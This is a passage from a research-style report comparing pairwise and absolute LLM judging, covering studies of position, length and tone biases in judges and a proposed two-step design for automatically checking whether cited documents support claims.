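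The comparisons also depended on the wording of the prompt. Llama-2 7B chose the first summary as the more consistent one 17% of the time with one prompt and 56% of the time with another, which asked about consistency "relative to the passage". Every pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen the first summary 50% of the time. FlanT5-11B also preferred the second position. Adjusting its decision threshold so that each position won equally often raised its accuracy for consistency from 70% to 77%.

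Liu and colleagues also tested whether ratings fail only because models use some grades too often. They adjusted the models' coherence ratings to match the overall distribution of human scores. The average error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 points for stories but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 for summaries, so uneven use of the scale can't fully explain the errors.

### Turning comparisons into grades

In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) ranked ten documents by writing style according to their own taste, then tested how well GPT-3.5-turbo could recover the order. Kendall's τ was 0.79 when the model compared all 45 pairs and 0.61 when it rated each document from 1 to 10. If there were no ties, the model matched their order on about 40 pairs by comparing and about 36 by rating.

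Selecting training text for language models requires a score for every document. To produce these scores, researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo compare 250,000 pairs of documents for each of four qualities, then trained a small model to give documents scores that predict the winners.

*LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) uses a similar method to grade essays. An LLM judge compares 5,000 pairs of essays in both orders, and a pair counts as a tie if the two answers conflict. A small neural network learns a score for each essay from these results, and *LCES* then stretches the scores to fit the grading scale.

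The researchers compared this with two absolute methods. In one, the model gives each essay an overall score. In the other, it scores several traits separately and the program combines the scores. The table shows how well GPT-4o's results matched human grades on two sets of essays. Weighted κ is a version of Cohen's κ that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Method | TOEFL11, weighted κ | TOEFL11, rank correlation | ASAP, weighted κ | ASAP, rank correlation |
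|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.238 | 0.285 | 0.509 | 0.585 |
| Trait by trait | 0.532 | 0.695 | 0.491 | 0.589 |
| Comparison | 0.645 | 0.730 | 0.653 | 0.732 |

Across five models and two sets of essays, comparing essays in pairs gave the highest weighted κ in nine of the ten cases. The exception was Mistral 7B on the TOEFL11 essays, where scoring trait by trait did better (0.594 against 0.536). Mistral gave inconsistent answers for 51% of those pairs when their order was reversed, compared with 17% for GPT-4o.

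Part of the gain came from matching the human scale. On TOEFL11, GPT-4o's comparisons beat its trait scores by 0.113 in weighted κ but by only 0.035 in rank correlation, so the two methods ranked the essays almost equally well. On ASAP, comparison kept most of its lead in rank correlation.

The neural network also helped, because it predicts an essay's score from a numerical representation of the text, and comparisons involving one essay can therefore make the scores of similar essays more accurate. With the same GPT-4o comparisons, it did better than two standard methods that use only wins and losses. The separate ratings weren't processed by a network like this, so the results don't isolate the effect of the kind of question.

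Stretching the scores also assumes that the essays cover the whole grading scale. If every essay in a class is poor, the best one still gets the top grade.

### Legal drafts at three levels of quality

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with practising lawyers. It used 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private test set owned by the legal AI company Harvey. The tasks include revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour and preparing questions for potential jurors.

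Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 drafts for each task at each of three levels. Its prompt asked for excellent, good or intermediate work and applied the same level to six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance.

The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one draft from each level and either scored all three with a rubric or chose the better draft in each of the three pairs. Lawyers alternated between the two methods and never used both on the same task. They gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons.

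Legal experts wrote the rubric for each task, a checklist of two to 26 criteria. Drafts gained points for the right content, structure and style, and lost points for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material.

| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the draft from the higher level | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

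For rubrics, the draft with the higher score wins, and a tie counts as half a win. The 95% confidence intervals for the difference between the methods are 0.49 to 1.02 for rank correlation and 0.07 to 0.19 for win rate.

How much time comparison saves depends on the number of drafts. Three drafts need three rubric scores or three comparisons, so comparing takes less than half as long. But six drafts make 15 pairs, and at these speeds comparing them all would take about as long as scoring the six drafts. With more than six drafts, comparison would be slower unless the lawyers skipped some pairs.

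### Why one gap looks much larger than the other

Comparison leads by 0.758 in rank correlation but by only 0.127 in win rate. A small part of this difference comes from the scales, since guessing gives a rank correlation of 0 but a win rate of 0.5. The correction for guessing described earlier turns the win rates into 0.338 and 0.084, which doubles the win-rate gap to 0.254.

Most of the rest comes from pooling, because the rank correlation combines all the lawyers' judgments on a task first, while the win rate treats each judgment separately. An average of 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels. If each lawyer independently picks the better draft 66.9% of the time, a majority vote of 17 is right about 93% of the time, compared with only about 64% if each lawyer is right 54.2% of the time. Majority voting would therefore widen the gap from 13 percentage points to 29.

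The actual results are similar. The combined comparisons put a pair of levels in the intended order on 83% to 97% of the tasks, depending on the pair, while the averaged rubric scores did so on 53% to 60%.

Yang and colleagues point out that pooling more comparisons will recover the intended order as long as lawyers tend to prefer the better draft and make independent errors. Two lawyers who judged the same pair of levels agreed 55.3% of the time, close to the 55.7% expected if their errors were independent. Pooling more rubric scores also averages out random errors, but the average might still not follow the intended order if the rubric measures something else.

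The 0.908 is therefore a good measure of how well a group of lawyers can rank the three levels. It is much less useful for judging the reliability of a single comparison, since a third of the comparisons went against the intended order.

### LLM graders

Yang and colleagues gave the same work to eight LLM graders, and all eight had a higher win rate when comparing than when using the rubrics. The table shows four of the graders.

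| Grader | Win rate by comparison | Win rate by rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.599 | 0.427 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.702 | 0.449 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.852 | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.890 | 0.465 |

GPT-5.4's rank correlation was 0.421 when it compared drafts and −0.250 when it scored them with a rubric, so its rubric scores tended to put the levels in the wrong order. This was mainly because it deducted more points from better drafts. Its average deduction rose from 1.9 for intermediate drafts to 2.3 for good ones and 3.0 for excellent ones, while the average points it awarded rose from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3.

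When the researchers ignored the deductions, GPT-5.4's rubric scores put 71% of the pairs of levels in the intended order across the 30 tasks, up from 37%. Its comparisons also put 71% in the intended order, so the deductions accounted for all of comparison's advantage over the rubrics on this measure for GPT-5.4. Some of the deductions may have been correct, since a longer and more ambitious draft has more room for mistakes. Ignoring deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

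The high win rates of the Claude models don't prove that they are better judges of legal work than the lawyers. In 99.3% of the pairs that the lawyers compared, the draft from the higher level was also the longer one. A program that always picked the longer draft would have scored higher than every grader in the table.

### Was it quality or length?

To separate length from quality, the researchers had Claude write new versions of the weaker drafts. If an excellent draft was 400 words longer than the weaker one, the new version was about 400 words longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the new versions in place of the weaker drafts. The excellent drafts' win rate on these pairs fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

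Yang and colleagues use a simple model to interpret this drop. *L* is the effect of being longer, and *Q* is the effect of everything else:

0.5 + *Q* + *L* = 0.703

0.5 + *Q* − *L* = 0.437

This gives *L* = 0.133 and *Q* = 0.070. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the excellent drafts' original advantage over chance, and they would win about 57% of the time against weaker drafts of equal length. The estimate is rough, and the confidence interval for the share that length doesn't explain runs from 6% to 57%.

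Preferring longer legal drafts isn't necessarily a bias here, because a longer one may cover more exceptions and explain its reasoning better. The new versions may also have been better than the originals in ways the lawyers were right to reward. Still, the experiment makes it hard to treat the original win rate as a measure of how well lawyers recognise good legal analysis.

### What the legal result means for support

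The intended order is uncertain because it comes from the instructions in a prompt. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed the approach, but nobody confirmed that each "excellent" draft was better than the "good" one paired with it. The researchers also checked the levels by having GPT-5.4 compare drafts. It preferred the excellent draft to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good draft to the intermediate one in 67 of 100. Because this check was comparative, it may have favoured differences that are easy to see side by side.

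Real drafts are also more mixed. One might be precise but incomplete. Yang and colleagues therefore generated drafts that varied in level across the six qualities and had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs. Its win rate was 0.58 when it compared drafts directly and 0.45 when it used a rubric, so the gap isn't limited to drafts that are better or worse in every respect. Lawyers didn't judge these mixed drafts.

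A larger problem for applying the result to LLM judges is that the two methods differed in more than the number of drafts shown. Lawyers gave an overall opinion when comparing two drafts but worked through a detailed rubric when assessing one. No lawyer gave a single draft an overall grade, which would have separated the effect of the rubric from the effect of seeing only one draft.

The checklists may have measured the wrong things, and a different rubric might have done much better. When two drafts from different levels had scores for the same criterion, the scores were equal about three-quarters of the time. In the remaining cases, the draft from the higher level had the higher score only slightly more often than the lower one. When excellent drafts were compared with intermediate ones, the excellent draft had more points in 14.1% of all comparisons and fewer in 10.5%.

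Overall quality is also less clear-cut than support. Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that are hard to list in advance and that a checklist would miss. Whether a document supports a claim is a narrower question, and the SummEval experts agreed much more closely about consistency than about coverage. An absolute question about support therefore probably misses less than these legal rubrics did.

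## Biases that comparison makes worse

Length helped legal drafts win comparisons. A confident tone, flattery or coming first can also help an item win. An LLM judge may have the same biases when it scores items one at a time, but several studies have found that these biases change its verdict more often when it compares items.

The signal detection model can include such a preference. Suppose a judge likes the style of the worse of two items, which adds a bonus *b* to the evidence for it. The judge then picks the better item with probability

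*P* = Φ((d′ − *b*)/√2)

With d′ = 1.5, accuracy falls from 86% without a bonus to 64% when *b* = 1 and 36% when *b* = 2. A bonus does less harm if the judge detects the real difference more reliably. With d′ = 3, a bonus of 1 lowers accuracy only from 98% to 92%.

If the judge scored both items separately on a fine scale and gave style the same bonus, it would make the same mistakes as when comparing them. In this model, comparison can therefore do worse for only two reasons. Seeing the items side by side may make the judge give style more weight, which would be a real fault of comparison. Or the separate scores may be too coarse to show a small style bonus, in which case they also hide small differences in quality.

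### Planting attractive features

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested three features of answers: assertiveness (sounding authoritative and certain), prolixity (using dense and elaborate language) and sycophancy (being exceptionally polite and agreeable). OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote answers to add each feature, with instructions not to change any facts or correct any mistakes.

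The main test used answers from six older chatbots to the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a common benchmark. The judge first chose between two answers. The researchers then rewrote the lower-ranked answer and asked again, counting a flip if the judge now preferred it. They repeated the test with the judge scoring each answer separately from 1 to 7, treating the answer with the higher score as the winner.

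| Judge | Flips with separate scores | Flips with comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

The average was about 35% for comparison and 9% for separate scores. Each comparison combined the judge's answers in both orders, so a habit of choosing the first answer can't explain the gap.

The answer the judge had ranked lower wasn't always the worse one, so some flips may have corrected a mistake, and the 35% isn't an error rate. The test also had no control in which o3-mini rewrote an answer without adding a feature. Comparisons flipped at almost the same rate for all three features (35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%), so part of the effect may come simply from having a newer model rewrite the answer.

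Coarse scores probably explain some of the gap too. In another test, where both answers followed their instructions equally well, the separate scores tied 85–93% of the time. The comparisons tied only 2–7% of the time, even though the judge could declare a tie. The ties were correct in that test, but their frequency suggests that the scores were effectively whole numbers. On such a scale, an answer one point behind has to gain two points to win, because gaining one only produces a tie.

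Another test gives better evidence that comparison itself causes the problem. Each prompt had three formatting rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. One answer followed all three, while the other sounded assertive but broke at least one. When the assertive answer had broken only one or two rules, the two larger judges became much less accurate at comparing, but their separate scores stayed about as accurate as before. The separate scores were therefore fine-grained enough to tell the answers apart, and the judges seem to have given tone more weight when they compared.

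Tripathi and colleagues recommend absolute scores for tasks such as checking correctness or whether an answer follows instructions. They consider pairwise choices a poor fit for answers of similar quality, because a forced choice exaggerates small gaps. Whether a document supports a claim is a matter of correctness, so this advice would favour absolute questions for checking citations. However, the advice is based on four open models from 2024, and they left out GPT models, partly because those had a strong bias toward one position.

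### Why side-by-side judges favour style

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that whether comparative or absolute questions work better depends on the pairs of answers being judged. The study used 1,131 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar. In the adversarial pairs, the worse answer looks good but doesn't do what the user asked. In one of them, the user asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The better answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. The worse one lists uses of AI in cars, medicine and finance, which looks more thorough but ignores the request for a single example.

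The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label. PRePair is a remedy that Jeong and colleagues propose.

| Judge | Adversarial: separate | Adversarial: compared | Adversarial: PRePair | Ordinary: separate | Ordinary: compared | Ordinary: PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
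| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

GPT-3.5 got 36% of the adversarial pairs right, while random guessing would get half, so it favored the worse answers. In the model above, the style of those answers outweighed the judge's sensitivity by about half a unit. Coarse scores can't explain the gap on these pairs, because the separate scores were probability-weighted averages, which rarely tie.

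The gap shrinks as the judges improve. Separate scoring led by 16 percentage points with GPT-3.5 but by only 2 points, or six of the 319 pairs, with GPT-4o. The model predicts this if stronger judges detect the real difference more clearly.

On ordinary pairs, all four judges did better by comparing than by scoring separately. These tests allowed ties and used plain scores, which would put separate scoring at a disadvantage. But comparison still beat probability-weighted scores by 4 to 12 points on RewardBench's 358 chat pairs, which had no ties in the labels. However, one smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, did 12.6 points better with separate scores on the ordinary MT-Bench pairs.

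Jeong and colleagues suggest that seeing answers side by side draws a judge's attention to whatever is easiest to compare. They liken the judge to an interviewer who picks the more fluent speaker for an engineering job, and cite studies from the 1970s in which people simplified hard choices by ignoring some of the information. A judge can compare length and tone at a glance, but has to read an answer closely to check whether it follows its instructions.

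This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary length or tone separately. The best evidence for it comes from 100 wrong verdicts in which the judge explained each answer's strengths and weaknesses. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the flaw in the worse answer but gave it too little weight and chose that answer anyway.

### Examining each answer alone first

PRePair tries to fix this by having the judge write a short assessment of each answer in a separate prompt. The judge then receives both assessments in a final prompt and picks the better answer.

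Across six judges, PRePair raised accuracy on the adversarial pairs by an average of 11 percentage points over ordinary comparison. Most of this gain came from the weaker judges, and GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points. On the ordinary pairs, PRePair made little difference for two of four judges and lowered the accuracy of the other two by about 3 points, but it still beat separate scoring for all four.

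A control shows that isolation matters for GPT-3.5. In it, the judge assessed the answers one after the other in the same format, but could see both throughout. GPT-3.5 scored 37.6% on the adversarial pairs, hardly better than with ordinary comparison, but 54.2% when it saw only one answer at a time. GPT-4o scored 86.2% in both conditions. Asking the judge to reason before an ordinary comparison didn't help either, and lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.9% to 83.1%.

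PRePair needs one extra prompt for each answer, but the judge can reuse the resulting assessment whenever that answer appears in a comparison. With documents, the judge could write down what each one says about the claim before choosing among them. None of these experiments tested PRePair that way. If the judge missed the supporting sentence in its early assessment, the mistake could carry into the final choice.

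### Being right in both orders

Order effects are the easiest bias to detect, because swapping two items doesn't change their quality. They also can't occur when a judge sees one item at a time. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a reward model (a model trained to score answers) that judged each answer separately reversed 0.2% of its verdicts, while a judge that compared them reversed 22%.

Testing both orders is now standard practice, according to *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), and many studies report consistent accuracy:

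consistent accuracy = (pairs judged correctly in both orders) / (all pairs)

A judge that picks at random each time scores 25%, and one that always picks the first answer scores 0%, although both would get 50% on ordinary accuracy.

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) used this measure in ContextualJudgeBench, which is closer to citation checking than most tests of judges. Each of its 2,000 items has a user's request, a source text and two answers based on that text. The judge should prefer the answer that is more faithful to the source, or the more complete one if both are faithful, or the more concise one if they are also equally complete. A separate group of items tests whether the judge recognises when the right response is to say that the source doesn't contain the answer.

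The best judge, OpenAI's o1, had an average consistent accuracy of 55.3%. This varied a great deal with the difference between the answers.

| Difference between the answers | Answering questions | Summarising |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 84.4% | 59.2% |
| Completeness | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Conciseness | 15.3% | 27.0% |

The average therefore understates how well o1 could spot an unfaithful answer to a question. It is also lower than o1 would score if each pair of answers were shown in only one order. When the better answer always came second, o1 was right 66.2% of the time.

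This affects how o1 compares with MiniCheck, which scored each answer separately against the source. MiniCheck scored 70.4% for faithful summaries and o1 scored 59.2%, but guessing would get MiniCheck 50% and o1 only 25%, because order can't affect MiniCheck. In the single-order test, o1 scored 66.8% on summaries and 90.0% on questions, against 70.4% and 83.2% for MiniCheck. A small specialised checker that asked absolute questions was therefore roughly as good as the best general model of the time was at comparing, though this is weak evidence about the questions themselves because the models differ.

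The 15.3% for concise answers is worse than chance. The worse answers in that group averaged 281 tokens, against 116 for the better ones, and many had direct quotations from the source added. Length evidently affected the judges' decisions despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore it. The quotations may also have made the longer answers look more faithful, though both answers were meant to be equally faithful.

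*RAGferee* (Coman and colleagues, 2025) later trained reward models on 4,000 preference pairs that favor grounding in the source over style. On ContextualJudgeBench, these models beat earlier reward models of at least 70 billion parameters by 15.5 points. That gain is relative to those reward models, not to o1's score of 55.3%.

Current general models would probably do much better than o1 did. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges released between 2024 and early 2026. On JudgeBench, another hard test in which one answer is objectively correct, GPT-4o agreed with the labels 67% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 96% of the time. They also ran 16 of the judges repeatedly with each pair in both orders. The median judge changed its verdict with the order on 9% of the MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the JudgeBench pairs.

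Order effects varied widely, even within a model family. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first answer almost exactly half of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash deviated from half by 12.5 percentage points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Qwen also gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated prompts with the answers in the same order, so a test that only repeated prompts would have made it look like one of the most reliable judges.

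Norman and colleagues also conclude that the preference for longer answers is now very small, with a correlation between length and verdict below 0.011 for every judge. These figures look too small to be right. With MT-Bench's 2,391 pairs, even a judge unaffected by length would often show a correlation of about 0.02 by chance. Combining the two answer orders may have cancelled the effect. Norman and colleagues warn that they used only one prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 usually chose the longer legal draft, which is another reason to doubt their conclusion.

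### Rankings can survive biased verdicts

A judge can make many biased choices and still rank models correctly. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested this on five sets of questions with known answers, including school maths and graduate-level science. They ranked 10 to 27 models on each set by the share of questions answered correctly. Then they had a judge compare the models' answers without seeing the correct ones, and ranked the models with the Bradley-Terry formula:

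P(model *i* beats model *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

Here θ is a model's strength, chosen to best fit all the wins and losses. With the small open model gpt-oss-20b as judge, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 on four of the five sets. 6–9% of pairs of models were in the wrong order.

The exception was SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions that gpt-oss-20b itself answered correctly only 4.9% of the time. The table shows Kendall's τ between the judge's ranking and the true one. For the separate verdicts, the judge marked each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted.

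| Judge | Judge's own accuracy | τ from comparisons | τ from separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The correlation above 0.9 holds when the judge can do the task reasonably well. With weak judges, comparisons did better than separate verdicts in three of four cases, but the rankings were far from perfect. Phi-4's negative result also has a special cause. Phi-4 marked most "I don't know" answers as incorrect, which penalised the more cautious models, while the comparisons left such answers out.

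An invented example shows how errors can average out. Suppose model X answers 60% of questions correctly and model Y 50%, independently of each other. On 30% of questions only X is right, and on 20% only Y is. When exactly one is right, the judge picks that one just 65% of the time. On the other half of the questions it goes by style, which favours X and Y equally often. X's share of wins is then

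0.30 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.515

X has about a 62% chance of being ahead in the ranking after 100 comparisons and a 99.9% chance after 10,000, but the judge still gets 35% of the important verdicts wrong.

This works only if the bias isn't tied to one of the models. Suppose Y always sounds more confident, and the judge picks Y's answer on 60% of the questions where style decides. X's share of wins falls to 46.5%, and more comparisons then make the wrong ranking more certain. Tripathi and colleagues created this kind of bias by making all the answers from the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models climbed sharply in a ranking based on comparisons, and less in one based on separate scores.

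In Remeli and Hardt's data, style sometimes even helped. About 58% of their pairs had two correct or two incorrect answers, yet those pairs alone gave a τ of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all pairs. One reason was that weaker models often failed to stop after answering and repeated themselves, and judges were less likely to pick those answers. Adding repetition to answers that had none confirmed the effect. When both answers were correct or both incorrect, answer A won 65% of the time when neither had repetition, 29% when only A had it and 81% when only B had it. When exactly one answer was correct, adding repetition had no clear effect, but that test had only 108 pairs and can't rule out a moderate one.

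Adjusting the rankings for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family changed them only slightly. But Remeli and Hardt didn't test models that try to win comparisons. The rankings partly relied on the natural link between looking good and being correct, and planted features break that link.

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) reports a similar contrast with three frontier judges and 32 models. The judges agreed nearly perfectly when ranking whole models, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but their agreement on individual samples was fragile.

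### What could pull a judge to the wrong document

Choosing a citation is more like giving a single verdict than producing a ranking, because a judge's good choices elsewhere don't help a reader who follows a bad citation. None of these studies planted features in source documents, so the last column of the table is inferred from how judges treat answers.

| Feature | What researchers tested | Possible effect on a selection prompt |
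|---|---|---|
| Length | Judges often preferred longer answers, including some with needless material | A long report on the subject beats a short passage that supports the claim |
| Confident tone | Assertive rewriting flipped comparisons between answers | A press release beats a cautious study |
| Shared wording | Judges preferred answers with added quotations, though these were also longer | A document that repeats the claim's words beats one that supports it in other words |
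| Prestige of source | GPT-5.5 preferred answers with citations when the content was otherwise the same | A famous journal or institution beats a little-known source |

In the Eastgate example, passage A supports the claim, but it is plainly worded and the reader has to do a subtraction to see the support. Suppose a press release says, "The Eastgate bus lane has transformed the average trip to the station, which is now dramatically shorter." It sounds certain and repeats much of the claim's wording, but doesn't say how many minutes passengers save. A judge that checks the numbers should choose passage A, but a weaker one might choose the press release. An absolute question about passage A would at least avoid that comparison.

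An absolute question can also produce biased answers, because the same press release could get an undeserved "yes" when judged alone. Tripathi and colleagues' separate scores also flipped in 9% of cases. Passage C, which contradicts the claim in similar words, would be a problem for a judge that relies on shared wording with either kind of question.

Style bias is probably most dangerous when no document in the set supports the claim. The repetition experiment suggests that style matters most when neither item is better on substance. If the judge can't answer "none", it may well pick a document for its length or tone.

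When a judge selects from more than two items, a third item can also change its choice between the first two. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one answer and checked the order of the other two. That order reversed in 7–11% of cases when the replaced answer came last in the prompt and in 14–17% when it came first. This suggests that adding or removing an irrelevant document could sometimes change which of two better documents the judge picks. Scoring each document separately avoids this problem because the judge never sees the others.

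Some of these biases would also build up over many citations. If a judge reliably favours press releases, a system that uses that judge to replace weak citations will cite more and more of them. Shuffling the documents can average out an order effect, but it won't remove a bias towards the confident tone of press releases, which is the same in any position.

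## Designing an automatic support evaluation

A comparative question can show that the cited document is the best source in a set, and an absolute question can show whether it is good enough. An evaluation can ask both, in two steps:

1. **Selection.** The judge sees the claim, the cited document and several others in shuffled order, and a "none" option. Nothing in the prompt reveals which document the writer cited. The judge picks the document that best supports the claim, or "none".
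2. **Check.** In a new prompt, the judge sees only the claim and the document it picked, and says whether the document supports the claim exactly as worded.

Suppose a writer cites passage B for the Eastgate claim when passage A was available. The first step should catch this, because A supports the claim better. If A isn't in the set, the judge may pick B as the closest match, and the check should then reject B. The check also has to catch overstated claims, such as that the bus lane caused the shorter trips. Passage A is still the best of the three for that claim, so selection alone can't reveal the overstatement.

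If the judge wrongly accepts a document in both steps, the error goes undetected. Using a different model for the check helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an evaluator tests 200 claims with five documents each. The judge picks the cited document 150 times, another document 20 times and "none" 30 times. The check confirms support in 135 of those 150 cases.

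| Figure | What it measures | What to call it |
|---|---|---|
| 150/200 = 75% | How often the cited document beat the other four and "none" | Blind selection rate |
| 135/150 = 90% | How often a cited document that won also passed the check | Confirmation rate among selected citations |
| 135/200 = 67.5% | How often the cited document passed both steps | Confirmed citation rate |
| 20/200 = 10% | How often the judge preferred another document | Citations that may have a better source |
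| 30/200 = 15% | How often the judge found no support in the set | Claims that may lack support |

Measuring the judge's accuracy requires human labels, so none of these figures measures it. The 90% is the easiest to misuse, because the first step removed 50 citations, probably including many of the worst. The 67.5% has a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 74% from random variation alone.

The evaluator should also run the yes-or-no check on the cited document for the other 50 claims. Suppose it accepts 14 of the 20 for which the judge chose another document and six of the 30 for which the judge chose "none". The yes-or-no pass rate is then 155/200, or 77.5%. The 14 citations may be adequate even though another document is as good or better. For the other six, the two verdicts contradict each other, so a person should read them.

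Human labels can turn the confirmed rate into an estimate of how many citations really support their claims. If the procedure confirms a share *H* of good citations and a share *F* of bad ones, and *q* is the confirmed rate, the true share is

π = (*q* − *F*) / (*H* − *F*)

With *H* = 0.80 and *F* = 0.05, a confirmed rate of 67.5% implies that about 83% of the citations are good. This estimate holds only if the labelled citations resemble the ones in the evaluation.

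### Does the selection step improve the verdict?

Suppose the judge in the signal detection model has d′ = 1.5 and a cut-off of 0.75, and none of the other four documents supports the claim. A plain check accepts 77% of good citations and 23% of bad ones. Adding the selection step lowers these rates to 62% and 14%. But a plain check with a stricter cut-off could accept 67% of good citations and the same 14% of bad ones, so in this case it works better than adding the selection step.

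Selection helps in two situations. The first is when the set contains a document that supports the claim. A bad citation is then selected less than 9% of the time, and a plain check that strict would accept only about 56% of good citations, compared with 62% for the two steps. The second is when some claims make every document look good. If the evidence for documents in the same set has a correlation of 0.5, the two steps accept 69% of good citations and 11% of bad ones. A plain check that accepts the same share of bad citations accepts only 60% of good ones.

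In the model, the second step is also redundant if it uses the same evidence and cut-off as the "none" option, so it needs a stricter prompt, more of the document's text or a different LLM.

### Finding hard negatives

The other documents should be plausible, since unrelated ones inflate a judge's results. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence from tests that combine the answer options of several multiple-choice questions into one list. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, models had to match five questions to 20 options instead of choosing among four options for each. Accuracy fell by 3 percentage points for the strongest of 11 models and by 24 for the weakest. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with right answers to questions from other groups of five, every model did at least as well as it had with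 four options.

There are several ways to find plausible ones:

- Search the collection for the claim's wording and take the top results other than the cited document.
- Use documents that the same text cites for neighbouring claims, much as Eltahir and colleagues did with answer options.
- Take other passages from the cited document, if the evaluation concerns passages.
- Edit a supporting passage so that a number, place or date no longer matches. This is useful for testing the judge but not for auditing real citations.

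Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, had an LLM write wrong answers to 194 questions drawn from Arctic research papers by altering a number, a category or the direction of a change. A separate step kept only the answers that the paper contradicted. A support test can accept more kinds of negative, because a document that never mentions the fact doesn't support the claim either.

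A document that looks like a negative may support the claim. In the human study for *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, annotators graded documents that search systems had ranked in their top five, and found 27.8% of those without a positive label useful. A useful document doesn't necessarily support the claim, but unlabelled search results can't all count as wrong. Eltahir and colleagues screened their options by showing three models the right answer and asking whether any other option also answered the question. They flagged the question if two of the three models named another option. The same screen would work for documents, with a person reading the flagged cases.

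The cited document also shouldn't stand out for reasons unrelated to support. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of medical questions with images, lists features that can reveal the right option, such as greater length, more precise detail and a predictable position. For citations, the evaluator can cut passages to similar lengths, remove citation markers and hide source names. If the claim names its source ("according to the council"), the judge can match the names without reading the evidence.

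A simple control is to show the judge the documents without the claim and ask which one a writer cited. If the judge picks the cited document from sets of five much more than 20% of the time, the sets contain clues that identify it without the claim.

### How many documents, and in what order

Adding documents makes a lucky guess less likely but increases the risk that another document also supports the claim. If each added document has a 10% chance of supporting the claim, the chance that at least one does is 34% with four added documents and 86% with 19.

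No one seems to have published a test of how set size affects judgments of support. The nearest evidence is on school maths problems. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025), GPT-3.5 correctly chose "none of the above" 32% of the time with five options and 12% with 11. That model is very old, but the drop fits the theory. Four to six documents seems a sensible starting point for an audit, mainly because people can still inspect the whole set.

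If the evaluator only needs an average over many claims, one random order per claim is enough to keep position from favouring the cited document. A verdict on a single claim needs more than one order. Five documents have 120 possible orders, but five rotations (ABCDE, BCDEA and so on) put every document in every position once. The evaluator then counts how many rotations each document wins. If A wins four and B wins only when it comes first, A is the better choice. A three-to-two split should go to a person. Each document keeps mostly the same neighbours across rotations, so random orders are a reasonable alternative.

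Requiring the same answer in every order is stricter than voting. A judge that picks at random among five documents would choose the cited one in all five rotations only once in 3,125 tries. But this rule also rejects good citations when the judge has a mild position bias, so voting is better for estimating the support rate.

### What a "none" option does to accuracy

Most evidence about "none" options comes from exam questions whose right answer has been removed. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. DeepSeek-V3 answered 90.8% of the ordinary questions correctly, but only 65.7% when "none of the above" replaced the right answer. Adding "none" as a wrong option made little difference. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) found that accuracy fell by an average of 57%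 on MMLU and 50% on a private exam, with individual falls ranging from 10% to 93%.

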